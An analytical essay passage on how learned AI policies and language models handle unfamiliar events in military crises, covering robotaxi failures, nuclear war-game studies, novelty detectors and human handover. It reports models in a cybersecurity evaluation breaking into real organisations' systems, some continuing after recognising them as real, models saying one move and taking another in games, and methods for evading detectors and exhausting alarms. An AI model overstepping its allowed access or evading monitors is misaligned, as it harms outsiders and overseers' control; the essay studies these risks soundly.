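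Identical copies also have an advantage, because one update can repair them all. After the power cut, Waymo gave its whole fleet more information about regional outages. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that earlier that month the company had issued a software recall because some cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. But an update for power cuts may not help with other events. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the city's celebrations on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor asked for statewide standards. In November, California ordered the cars off its freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due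 to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

A long record of ordinary use may contain very few unforeseen events. In its account of the power cut, Waymo mentioned more than 100 million miles of driverless travel. However, a city-wide blackout tests the whole fleet under one set of conditions, so the thousands of signal crossings that hundreds of cars made that day are not independent trials. Likewise, one exercise that a hundred identical batteries completed without a mistake would not count as a hundred independent trials.

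### Tests that reached the real world

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, describes tests in which language models had to break into fictional computer systems and find hidden information. The models' instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

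Anthropic writes that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Its evidence is the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which varied. In all four runs involving one organisation, the oldest of the three models eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Another model considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. The newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although Anthropic would have preferred it to stop earlier.

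A belief that everything was fictional therefore can't explain all six runs. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what determines its actions. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that newer models are safer. It also reported that it was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

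The six runs came from a review of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor estimate of how often a model crosses such a boundary, because it depends on how many tests had an open connection and how many gave the model a reason to look beyond its intended target.

Armed forces could make a similar mistake with a planning tool. They hold exercises during periods of tension, sometimes with the same staff and networks they would use in a war. If someone loaded the wrong settings, a model might treat a real crisis as a drill and recommend steps its instructions allowed only in a drill. Telling the model that the situation is real would not completely solve this, because a model that has been through many realistic tests may still treat the situation as a test.

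The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. A rival's military might notice one, but it would see only a break-in from the other side's network during a crisis, with no way to tell that the model responsible had been told it was in an exercise.

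## Crisis simulations and what game results imply for a real crisis

There is no public record of two states facing each other in a crisis with learned policies on both sides, so researchers have staged such crises as games. In some, people command imagined machines, and in others, language models play the leaders.

### A war game with thinking machines

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the American research organisation RAND, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe a war game set in a future East Asia. The players represented China, the United States and American allies including Japan, and both sides had many autonomous weapons and AI decision aids. Because these machines were imaginary, the game shows how people expect such machines to act and how people respond to them, but it did not test any trained policy.

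The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, describes the game move by move. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States tried to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision aid. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

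China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans were bewildered and saw no point in the move, which failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two countries responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the two fleets. They withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

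Two misreadings caused much of this. China may have thought that sinking an empty ship and shooting down empty aircraft carried little risk, but its opponents treated those acts as intolerable. The Americans also could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant. In that case people had to interpret the machine's new behaviour, which is the reverse of a learned policy facing an unfamiliar rival.

RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. That effect is hard to see in the foundation's account, because the blockade and submarine campaign it describes would each take days. Misunderstanding seems enough to explain most of the escalatory steps.

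Based on the game, RAND expects escalation to be least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, as on the Japanese and American side, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as on China's. One game cannot test this, especially since China also had a more ambitious aim and different players, either of which could explain why it escalated. RAND notes that the results of war games depend on who plays, and it called the study exploratory and recommended further games. It also predicted that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation, but the game did not measure this.

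### Language models as leaders and advisers

Researchers can use language models to simulate the same crisis many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran war games in which models acted for invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

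In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis set in 2026. An American carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and the players advised the president in two rounds. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the others, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. How aggressive the models were also depended on whether they simulated a discussion among advisers or stated the team's decision directly. Neither method reproduced the effect of the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

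Both studies used models that are now old. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) later compared an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human council in a simulated Taiwan crisis. The AI council made recommendations on nearly every aspect of the crisis, while the human council concentrated on what it considered most pressing.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Its 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered the options,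 but the models received only verbal descriptions. On his scale, 450 is the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

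Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" and that he was concerned instead about the models' growing role in advising strategists.

### Why the models escalated

Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that returned to its starting positions while its rival advanced therefore generally lost territory, though the same move in a real crisis might have avoided a war.

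Under the rules, each nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe than the model intended, and the opponent did not know that this was an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, objects that accidents could only escalate. Of the three times that a model's action reached all-out nuclear war (1,000), two were accidents that happened to GPT-5.2, which had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other. Payne reports this, but elsewhere he describes GPT-5.2 as willing to reach 1,000, which those choices do not show. The accidents don't explain the widespread use of tactical weapons, though, because the models often chose them deliberately.

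League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result from a similar crisis in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). In their game, language models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The states held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When one side was given extra tactical nuclear weapons, the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. But when League and Dawson instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. They suggest that the objectives in a game, not the models' dispositions, may cause escalation.

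They ran each version only a few times and say their evidence is inconclusive. Their models could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. If their explanation is correct, it offers armed forces little reassurance, because military staff normally give a planning tool an objective.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the behaviour to the models' training data. Writing on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about accepting a defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. On this account, language models have been trained on fewer examples of rivals who want to back down than of rivals who want to win. Panda and Reddie add that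 games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war.

Jensen and colleagues avoided the problems of a scored game by asking for a single recommendation. Their benchmark, built by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, has 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses in all. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. These figures are much lower than Payne's, but they are shares of single answers, whereas Payne counted whole games, in which either side could cross the nuclear threshold on any turn.

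All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed for 67%. The instability was uneven, with consistent answers to some prompts and nearly random answers to others. If every prompt were equally uncertain, 43% complete agreement would imply that at least four answers agreed for about 82% of prompts, not 67%. A staff officer who asked a question only once would not know whether the answer was stable.

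### Whether any study varied how new the rival was

None of these studies varied how unfamiliar the rival's behaviour was. A study that did would keep the rival's strength and intentions the same and change only how far its behaviour departed from anything in the historical record.

Jensen and colleagues varied which country the model was advising and whether the text warned that the state's survival was at stake. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Experts based the scenarios on strategic-studies literature and records of past crises, then removed details that identified particular cases, so the situations resemble known ones by design.

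Payne considered using states with no historical resonance, but rejected the idea because it would address a different question, arguably one less useful to policymakers. His tournament did, however, include rivals that changed their behaviour during a game. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline. The median rating of its highest action in those games was 175, and it lost all four that it played against other models. Under a deadline the median rose to 900, and it won six of eight. On turn 18 of one deadline game, which lasted 19 turns, GPT-5.2 announced an action rated 350 but took one rated 80. Gemini described its opponent as consistently doing less than it said, and forecast a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war.

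Claude made a similar mistake in another game. With one turn left, it was close to winning and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. Payne observes that the models often identified the danger but still forecast restraint.

These games are the best evidence here on how language models handle a rival that departs from its habits, but they are limited evidence because the deadline was part of the scenario and the other model could have taken it into account. Payne also notes that the deadline games had different stories from the others, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

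The accidents also introduced unintended novelty. At least one occurred in 86% of games, and Payne says neither side could distinguish them from deliberate escalation. Some models treated their own accidents as an opportunity. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it unpredictable.

In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, experts with at least ten years' experience played randomised crisis games in 2023. The games differed in how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI, but not in how strangely the rival behaved. League and Dawson propose an experiment that would come closer to varying how unfamiliar a crisis is. It would start with a historical crisis exactly as it happened, change more and more of it, and record when a model stops repeating history.

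### One decision to fire

A single decision shows what can go wrong when an event is new. An air-defence policy sees a group of aircraft approaching and estimates the probability p that the rival is attacking. Waiting costs nothing if there is no attack and 10 if there is. Firing costs 6 if there is no attack, because the policy has killed people and perhaps started a war, and 2 if there is one, because some of the attack will still get through. The expected costs are

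waiting: 10p

firing: 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p

Firing is cheaper when 6 − 4p is less than 10p, which means when p is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43.

Suppose the aircraft are the rival's cargo drones, taking a shortcut across the border to bring supplies to a flooded town. They fly low and close together, as attackers did in training, which included no relief flights. The policy estimates the probability of an attack as p = 0.9. Its expected loss is 2.4 if it fires and 9 if it waits, so it fires. Because there was no attack, the actual loss is 6, and it would have been 0 if the policy had waited.

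The decision rule worked correctly here, but the estimate it relied on was wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would save the relief flight. But if p were 0.8 and the estimate were accurate, a policy with that threshold would wait, with an expected loss of 8, when firing would have an expected loss of 2.8.

A designer might instead correct for attacks being rarer in reality than in training. If half of the simulated encounters were attacks, p = 0.9 means that the network estimated the event to be nine times as likely in an attack as in peace. If only 1 real encounter in 100 is an attack, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:99, and p becomes about 0.08. Waiting then has an expected loss of about 0.8 and firing about 5.7, so the policy holds fire. But the network's training included no relief flights, so it had no experience on which to base the factor of nine. It could as easily have produced 0.999,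 which the same correction would lower only to 0.91, well above the threshold. KataGo likewise often put its chance of winning above 99% in games that it lost.

Many learned policies don't calculate p as a separate number. Palmas's gun controller, for example, chooses targets directly from its observation. The same mistake can then be hidden inside the policy, where no operator can check it.

### Four ways the policy might behave

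Firing at the relief flight is an overreaction. Hand-written software has made this kind of mistake, most clearly when Patriot classified a returning British aircraft as a missile. For learned policies, there is evidence of the separate failures that could lead to it. Neural networks can be confident about inputs far from their training data, and trained game agents can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. It is still conjecture that a learned weapon would combine these failures and fire on a harmless newcomer, since there is no public case of this.

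A policy might also freeze. If it put p, the probability of an attack, at 0.4, it would expect to lose 4 by waiting and 4.4 by firing, so it would wait, and unless its estimate changed it would still be waiting when the aircraft arrived. Waiting is right if the aircraft is the relief flight, but it loses 10 if the aircraft is part of a new form of attack. The best evidence for freezing comes from the driverless cars that stopped for traffic cones and at darkened signals, although cautious rules written by people may have caused both. GPT-5.2's passivity in games without a deadline looks similar, but nothing unfamiliar triggered it. Payne suspects that training to please human raters made it reluctant to escalate, but he can't prove this from outside the company.

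The third possibility is that the policy carries on as if nothing had changed. It might put p at 0.02, the value it gives to ordinary traffic. In this example the loss is 0 or 10, the same as for freezing, but people get less warning. An operator who sees an estimate of 0.4 can tell that something is odd, while one who sees 0.02 is likely to think it is a normal day.

The most extensive evidence is for learned systems carrying on as usual when circumstances change. The CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved, and KataGo played elsewhere on the board while the adversary closed its ring. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened in the game. League and Dawson describe this as reciting history instead of reasoning. Repeating such a test a thousand times would not reveal the bias,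 because it would affect every run in the same way.

The cost table also omits missed chances to end the crisis. If the strange flight were an envoy's aircraft, or a group turning back to show good faith, a policy that carried on with its routine would miss such a chance, but the table would still give it the "no attack" score of 0.

Finally, two policies could escalate in response to each other. Suppose both sides use the firing rule above, switch on their targeting radar whenever p is greater than 0.2, and triple their estimated odds of an attack when they detect the other's targeting radar. Side A sees a strange echo and puts p at 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, so it switches on its radar. Side B had put p at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A's radar raises B's odds to 1 to 3, so B switches on its own. A's odds then rise to 1 to 1, so p is 0.5. Firing now has an expected loss of 4 and waiting has an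 expected loss of 5, so A fires, although neither side had planned an attack.

A wrongly counted B's radar as independent evidence, when B had switched it on only because A had switched on its own. Two policies trained together might learn to recognise such reactions, but rival governments would train theirs separately.

Language models sometimes escalate together in games. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 of Payne's simulation, and the game was over by turn 7, but two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude identified the danger of a spiral in two games, and de-escalated in one but escalated sharply in the other. It is conjecture that weapon policies reacting to each other in the real world would escalate this way, and RAND's game shows only that people find such escalation plausible.

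### From the Go board to a crisis

The case for concern relies heavily on the Go program KataGo, which played better than any human but still lost to an opponent that a beginner could beat. There are several reasons, some stronger than others, to doubt that this result applies to a military crisis.

Unlike the Go adversary, a rival may never get a copy of a military policy to practise against. This makes a tailored attack less likely but still possible, since the ring attack also won games against Go programs that the adversary had never played. But nobody has shown that attacks transfer between two countries' weapon policies, so limited access is still a good reason to expect less deliberate exploitation.

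Crises are also rare, so a flaw would have few opportunities to do harm. Suppose one crisis in twenty contains an event that a policy badly misjudges. The chance of at least one such event is 40% over ten crises, compared with 99.4% over a hundred Go games at the same rate. But rarity makes each failure harder to foresee and correct. Developers can learn from an early loss in Go, whereas the first failure in a crisis may start a war.

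The rarity of real crises also limits the attacker, because a rival cannot rehearse in one. Its trick might fail when it mattered, and a cautious government would take that into account. The lack of rehearsal therefore gives a rival a reason to hold back, even if it is also a reason to expect exploitation. It mainly affects the defender, who has to trust a policy that has never been tested in a real crisis.

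The rival usually wants to avoid a war too, so it may not want to exploit the policy. This is more reassuring for some flaws than for others. If a policy fires too readily, a rival has good reason to avoid provoking it, unless it wants to be able to say that the other side shot first. If a policy freezes or carries on as before, a rival that learns this can take territory at little risk. In Payne's games without a deadline, the other models similarly learned that they could escalate against GPT-5.2 and it would hold back.

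None of this helps with events that nobody designed. A relief flight could lead the policy to make a mistake even if nobody had access to the policy, rehearsed against it or meant any harm. The Go results are weaker evidence about such events, because the adversary came from a long search for the strangest position it could exploit, and opponents that moved at random usually did much worse. The experiments show that a very strong policy can have large blind spots, even in a game whose rules are known exactly, but they did not measure how often an accidental event would expose one.

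The experiments with moved coins and renumbered computer networks are better guides to that question. Some of the changes caused almost complete failure, and others had little effect. These results support the expectation that unintended novelty will sometimes defeat a learned policy, but they don't provide a probability that anyone could apply to the next crisis. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a researcher who builds more concrete scenarios for language models similarly considers the models' nuclear games of limited use for understanding how real conflicts escalate.

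### What people do with the unfamiliar

A learned policy that misreads a new event may still do no worse than the person it replaces. In a U.S. Department of Defense simulation of an amphibious war, the players on both sides tried to control the conflict but misjudged how the other would respond to force. The China team avoided hitting American forces, not realising that its other attacks were already enough to bring the United States into the war. The U.S. team then struck the Chinese mainland, crossing China's red line.

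In the crisis games of CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most human players also felt pulled towards escalation as the conflict threatened to become a regional war, although they did not expect to gain much by escalating. Experienced planners can miss a new tactic. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said afterwards that war games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks at the end.

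Payne suggests that fear may have helped to restrain leaders such as Kennedy and Khrushchev, and that a language model reasons about nuclear war without fear. He also suggests that luck may explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, since it has been possible for only about 80 years. There is no reliable failure rate for human leaders to compare with a policy's.

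Lamparth and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison because they gave experts and models the same crisis. But they could measure only how much the two groups differed, since nobody knows which decisions would have kept the peace. A better test would give both groups an unfamiliar event whose cause the organisers had decided in advance, such as the relief flight, and count how often each group fired.

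People would have some advantages in that test. They know about floods and governments that make clumsy mistakes, even if no exercise has covered them, and they can call the other side and ask. A general language model has been trained on text about these things too, so it might do better than a policy trained only on simulated attacks. But knowledge helps only if there is time to use it, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British aircraft had about a minute to decide.

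## Tests of systems that detect the unfamiliar and hand over to people

People can apply their general knowledge to a strange event only if they are consulted in time. A developer can design a policy to refer decisions to people, but must then decide what should trigger a referral.

### Asking as a third option

In the relief-flight example, the expected loss is 10p from waiting and 6 − 4p from firing, where p is the policy's estimate of the probability of an attack. Suppose the policy can also hand the decision over to a person, with a loss of 3 whether or not there is an attack, to account for the delay and the chance that the person decides wrongly.

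Asking has a lower expected loss than waiting when 10p is more than 3, which means p is above 0.3. It has a lower expected loss than firing when 6 − 4p is more than 3, which means p is below 0.75. A policy that acts on its own estimate of p will therefore ask only when that estimate is between 0.3 and 0.75.

The policy mistakenly puts p at 0.9 for the relief flight, so it fires without asking and loses 6. Reducing the loss from asking helps only if that loss falls below 2.4, which is what the policy expects to lose by firing. If the policy put p at 0.999, the loss from asking would have to fall to about 2. A policy that puts p at 0.02 for a real attack won't ask either, and it loses 10.

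The third option helps when the policy is unsure, but these errors are confident ones, so the alarm must not depend on the policy's confidence. This counts against using the spread of the policy's own probabilities, although Sedlmeier and colleagues found that it could detect new states in their test environments. Other methods try to measure unfamiliarity separately.

### Distance from the training data

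One method compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the two are too far apart. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) does this for agents that learn from recorded data instead of by practice. It trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to restore noisy copies of familiar data. The model restores unfamiliar data badly, so the size of its error serves as a measure of how far an input is from the training data.

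The study set the detector to raise an alarm when the error exceeded the 99th percentile of errors on familiar samples. It then altered actions by random amounts, without choosing the alterations to escape the detector. Detection was nearly perfect for the largest alterations and much weaker for small ones.

A threshold at the 99th percentile also lets 1% of ordinary samples trigger the alarm. Palmas's air-defence policy makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so this threshold would cause a false alarm about every ten seconds.

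The drones on the relief flight fly low and close together, as attackers did in training, so the policy's inputs may not be unusual. The flood and the reason for the flight are new, but a detector can't flag a difference that its inputs don't contain. Connecting the detector to flight plans or a telephone line might help more than a better measure of distance from the training data.

### Disagreement among several networks

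Another method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. If five networks put the probability of an attack at 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.4, the spread is a warning that the data may not determine the answer. The average, 0.61, also falls in the range where the policy would refer the decision to a person.

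Networks in a committee can all make the same mistake because they share their training data. Several Go programs from different developers shared the ring weakness, so a committee of them might all have rated a doomed ring as safe. Five networks that had trained only on attacks could all classify a relief flight as an attack.

### Errors in predicting what comes next

A world model is a network that has learned to predict how a situation will develop. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) proposes continuing to use this model after training. The agent predicts the next few time steps, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the error to judge how far to trust its own decisions. The study tested this in simulation and in the real world.

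The agent in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses written rules to predict what should follow each action. It reports novelty when one rule fails several times in a row, or when predictions keep failing in the same state. Requiring repeated failures reduces false alarms. If 1% of steps produced an error by chance and the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million steps, or once in 28 hours at Palmas's pace of about ten steps a second. Real errors cluster, so false alarms would be more frequent than this.

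*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance, using an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft. Corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime were easy to detect. A measure of how common each state had been in training worked best for a stuck control. PEDM, which uses several networks to predict the next state, was best at detecting changes in the physics but was slow to react. The results for delayed observations need careful interpretation.

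Since no detector was best at everything, a developer might run all eight. If each independently gave a false alarm on 1% of steps, at least one would do so on about 8% of steps.

A world model can also be wrong, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that its errors can make a safety filter, which blocks dangerous actions, overconfident in unsafe situations. The paper proposes estimating the model's error during use and reducing the safety estimate accordingly. This works only after some error has appeared, and a rival that flew the usual patrol route until the last minute would cause no error until then.

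### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Each of these scores needs a threshold, and conformal prediction can set one with a guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer records the highest score on each of 99 ordinary days and sets the threshold at the 95th-smallest of these. If the next day is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm that day is at most 5%.

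This assumption, called exchangeability, means that every ordering of the days is equally probable, and it fails if an adversary chooses the day.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies the method to robots, with a threshold that changes during the task. The threshold is calibrated on successful runs, and the guarantee limits false alarms on new successful runs. The guarantee does not cover detecting failures, so an alarm that never went off would also satisfy it.

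*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined what happened to conformal prediction guarantees during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight supply-chain tasks, but their readings were barely correlated with how badly the guarantee failed (at most 0.19). Even when an alarm is correct, an officer may therefore learn little from it about whether the policy can still be trusted. A better predictor was how heavily a model relied on its single most important input, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the size of the failure across 16 tasks. Developers can check this reliance before deployment, but the study tested it only on classification tasks without an opponent.

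*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses robust conformal prediction, which tolerates some change in conditions. The method assumes that the new conditions lie within a stated statistical distance of the old ones, but nobody can state that distance for a rival's next move.

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no such limit, because it adjusts after every prediction. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compared the robust and adaptive versions in monitors that predicted collisions with walls and other vehicles. It describes the robust version's guarantee as slightly stronger, but only the adaptive version can handle every shift. The monitors looked five steps ahead, which would give half a second's warning at Palmas's pace.

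In the form that Gibbs and Candès proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), the monitor updates its working error allowance a after each prediction:

a(next) = a(now) + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a small step size, and miss is 1 if the last prediction was wrong and 0 otherwise. Each miss makes the monitor more cautious. If the allowance starts at α and α is below one half, the average error rate after T predictions is within (1 − α + γ) / (γT) of the target. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, that limit is 191/T. It is about 0.02 after 10,000 predictions, but 1.91 after 100, which is no constraint because error rates lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is therefore useful over long operation but not in the first minutes of a new situation, when a crisis may be decided.

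### An opponent who knows about the alarm

*OOD-RL-Bench* and *Beyond Penalization* tested detectors on faults and random noise. Neither included an opponent that knew about the detector and tried to avoid it, so their scores are better evidence of how well detectors handle accidents than of how well they handle enemies.

Carlini and Wagner ran a harder kind of test in image recognition, described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They designed new attacks against each of ten published detectors of deliberately altered images and were able to bypass all ten. However, they could edit every pixel, whereas a pilot cannot alter a radar's data so freely.

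The Go experiments also suggest that an adversary could train against a detector. Each repair to KataGo worked until somebody trained against the repaired program. An adversary could likewise be rewarded for winning without setting off the alarm. This would limit its choice of strategies and probably require more effort, but nobody seems to have run this experiment on a learned weapon policy.

A detector of unfamiliar play might well have flagged the ring attack, because the adversary played so strangely. It might also have flagged games against beginners, whom KataGo beats easily.

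### What false alarms cost

In the firing example, suppose that one flight in 1,000 is of a new kind at which the policy would wrongly fire. An alarm that catches 80% of these flights and makes the policy ask a person saves 3 for each flight caught, or 2.4 on average for each flight of the new kind. The other 999 flights are ordinary traffic with p = 0.02, for which waiting has an expected cost of 0.2, so each needless question adds 2.8.

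If the alarm goes off falsely on 1% of ordinary flights, it causes about ten needless questions per 1,000 flights. These cost 28 in total, far more than the 2.4 the alarm saves. The false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 1,200 for the alarm to save more than it costs.

The flat penalty of 3 probably exaggerates the problem, since a needless question in quiet traffic may take only a few seconds of an officer's attention. If each one added a penalty of 0.2, the ten questions would add 2 and the alarm would be barely worth having. The officer would still get about 13 questions for every flight that really was new.

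### Taking over at short notice

Most experiments on sudden handover concern cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from the automation when they felt ready. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster but generally made worse decisions.

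A drone flying at 10 metres a second crosses Palmas's 200-metre box in 20 seconds, so the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have taken over too late. Drivers also have an easier job than air-defence officers, because they can see the road ahead and the car has few options, while an officer may have to work out who is flying and why.

### Deferring to the machine

A person who has time may still accept whatever the machine recommends. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users responded about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, users followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew the instruments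 were always correct.

If an officer approved the shot at the relief flight 65% of the time, the average loss from asking would be 0.65 × 6 + 0.35 × 3, or 4.95. That is closer to the loss of 6 from not asking than to the loss of 3 that the example assumed for asking. Students are not trained officers, so the 65% is only an illustration.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to the military one in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a machine or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. Training might therefore reduce over-reliance, but a short course could increase it.

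How the system puts the question to the officer should also matter. A prompt such as "Attack, 90%: approve?" encourages agreement. A detector that reports only that the situation is unlike anything in training gives the officer a reason to look again, and the display could hold back the policy's recommendation until the officer has formed a view. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", and doubted whether one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

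### Alarms that people stop believing

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton told volunteers how reliable an alarm was and recorded how often they responded. About 90% of the volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If the officer who receives 13 needless questions for each useful one behaved the same way, he would examine only about one question in 14.

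Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied alerts that warn controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Nearly half were false, yet the team found no sign that more false alerts made controllers ignore the true ones. However, controllers can check an alert against the aircraft on their screens, while an officer told only that a situation is unfamiliar has nothing so definite to check. The laboratory result may therefore be the better guide for such an alarm.

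### A rival who sets off the alarm on purpose

Once a rival knows that strange behaviour makes a policy stop and ask a person, it can behave strangely to gain time, much as the protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless cars with traffic cones. A few drones flying looping paths ahead of the real attack might occupy the officers for a minute, and in Palmas's box the attack needs only 20 seconds. Several alarms at once would lengthen the delay, because requests for help can queue, as they did for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut.

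The rival could also fly unusual but harmless formations beforehand, so that officers respond to fewer alarms. If officers respond in proportion to the share of alarms that matter, nine harmless alarms for each dangerous one would cut their response rate to about 10%. The rival could exploit updates to the detector in a similar way. If developers add each harmless flight to the familiar data, the detector would gradually learn to accept the rival's odd formation.

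The policy's behaviour while it waits for an answer therefore matters as much as the alarm. If it holds fire, the rival can disable the defence by triggering the alarm. If it carries on as normal, the alarm prevents nothing. As a compromise, the policy could keep tracking, warn the other side by radio, and fire without an answer only at objects that cross a fixed line close to the defended site. This would limit what the rival could gain by causing delay, but the policy would still shoot down a lost relief drone that crossed the line.

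The trick has drawbacks for the rival too. Each odd flight gives the defender data and may provoke a shot, and a rival that wants to avoid war has little reason to blind the other side's air defence. But a government might want an incident. In June 2026, according to his office, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the US defence secretary whether his department had assessed adversaries' efforts to undermine American basing and overflight rights by causing or exploiting autonomous-weapon incidents.

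### What the official rules ask for

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires tests that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If a system can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from its operator. The directive's definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

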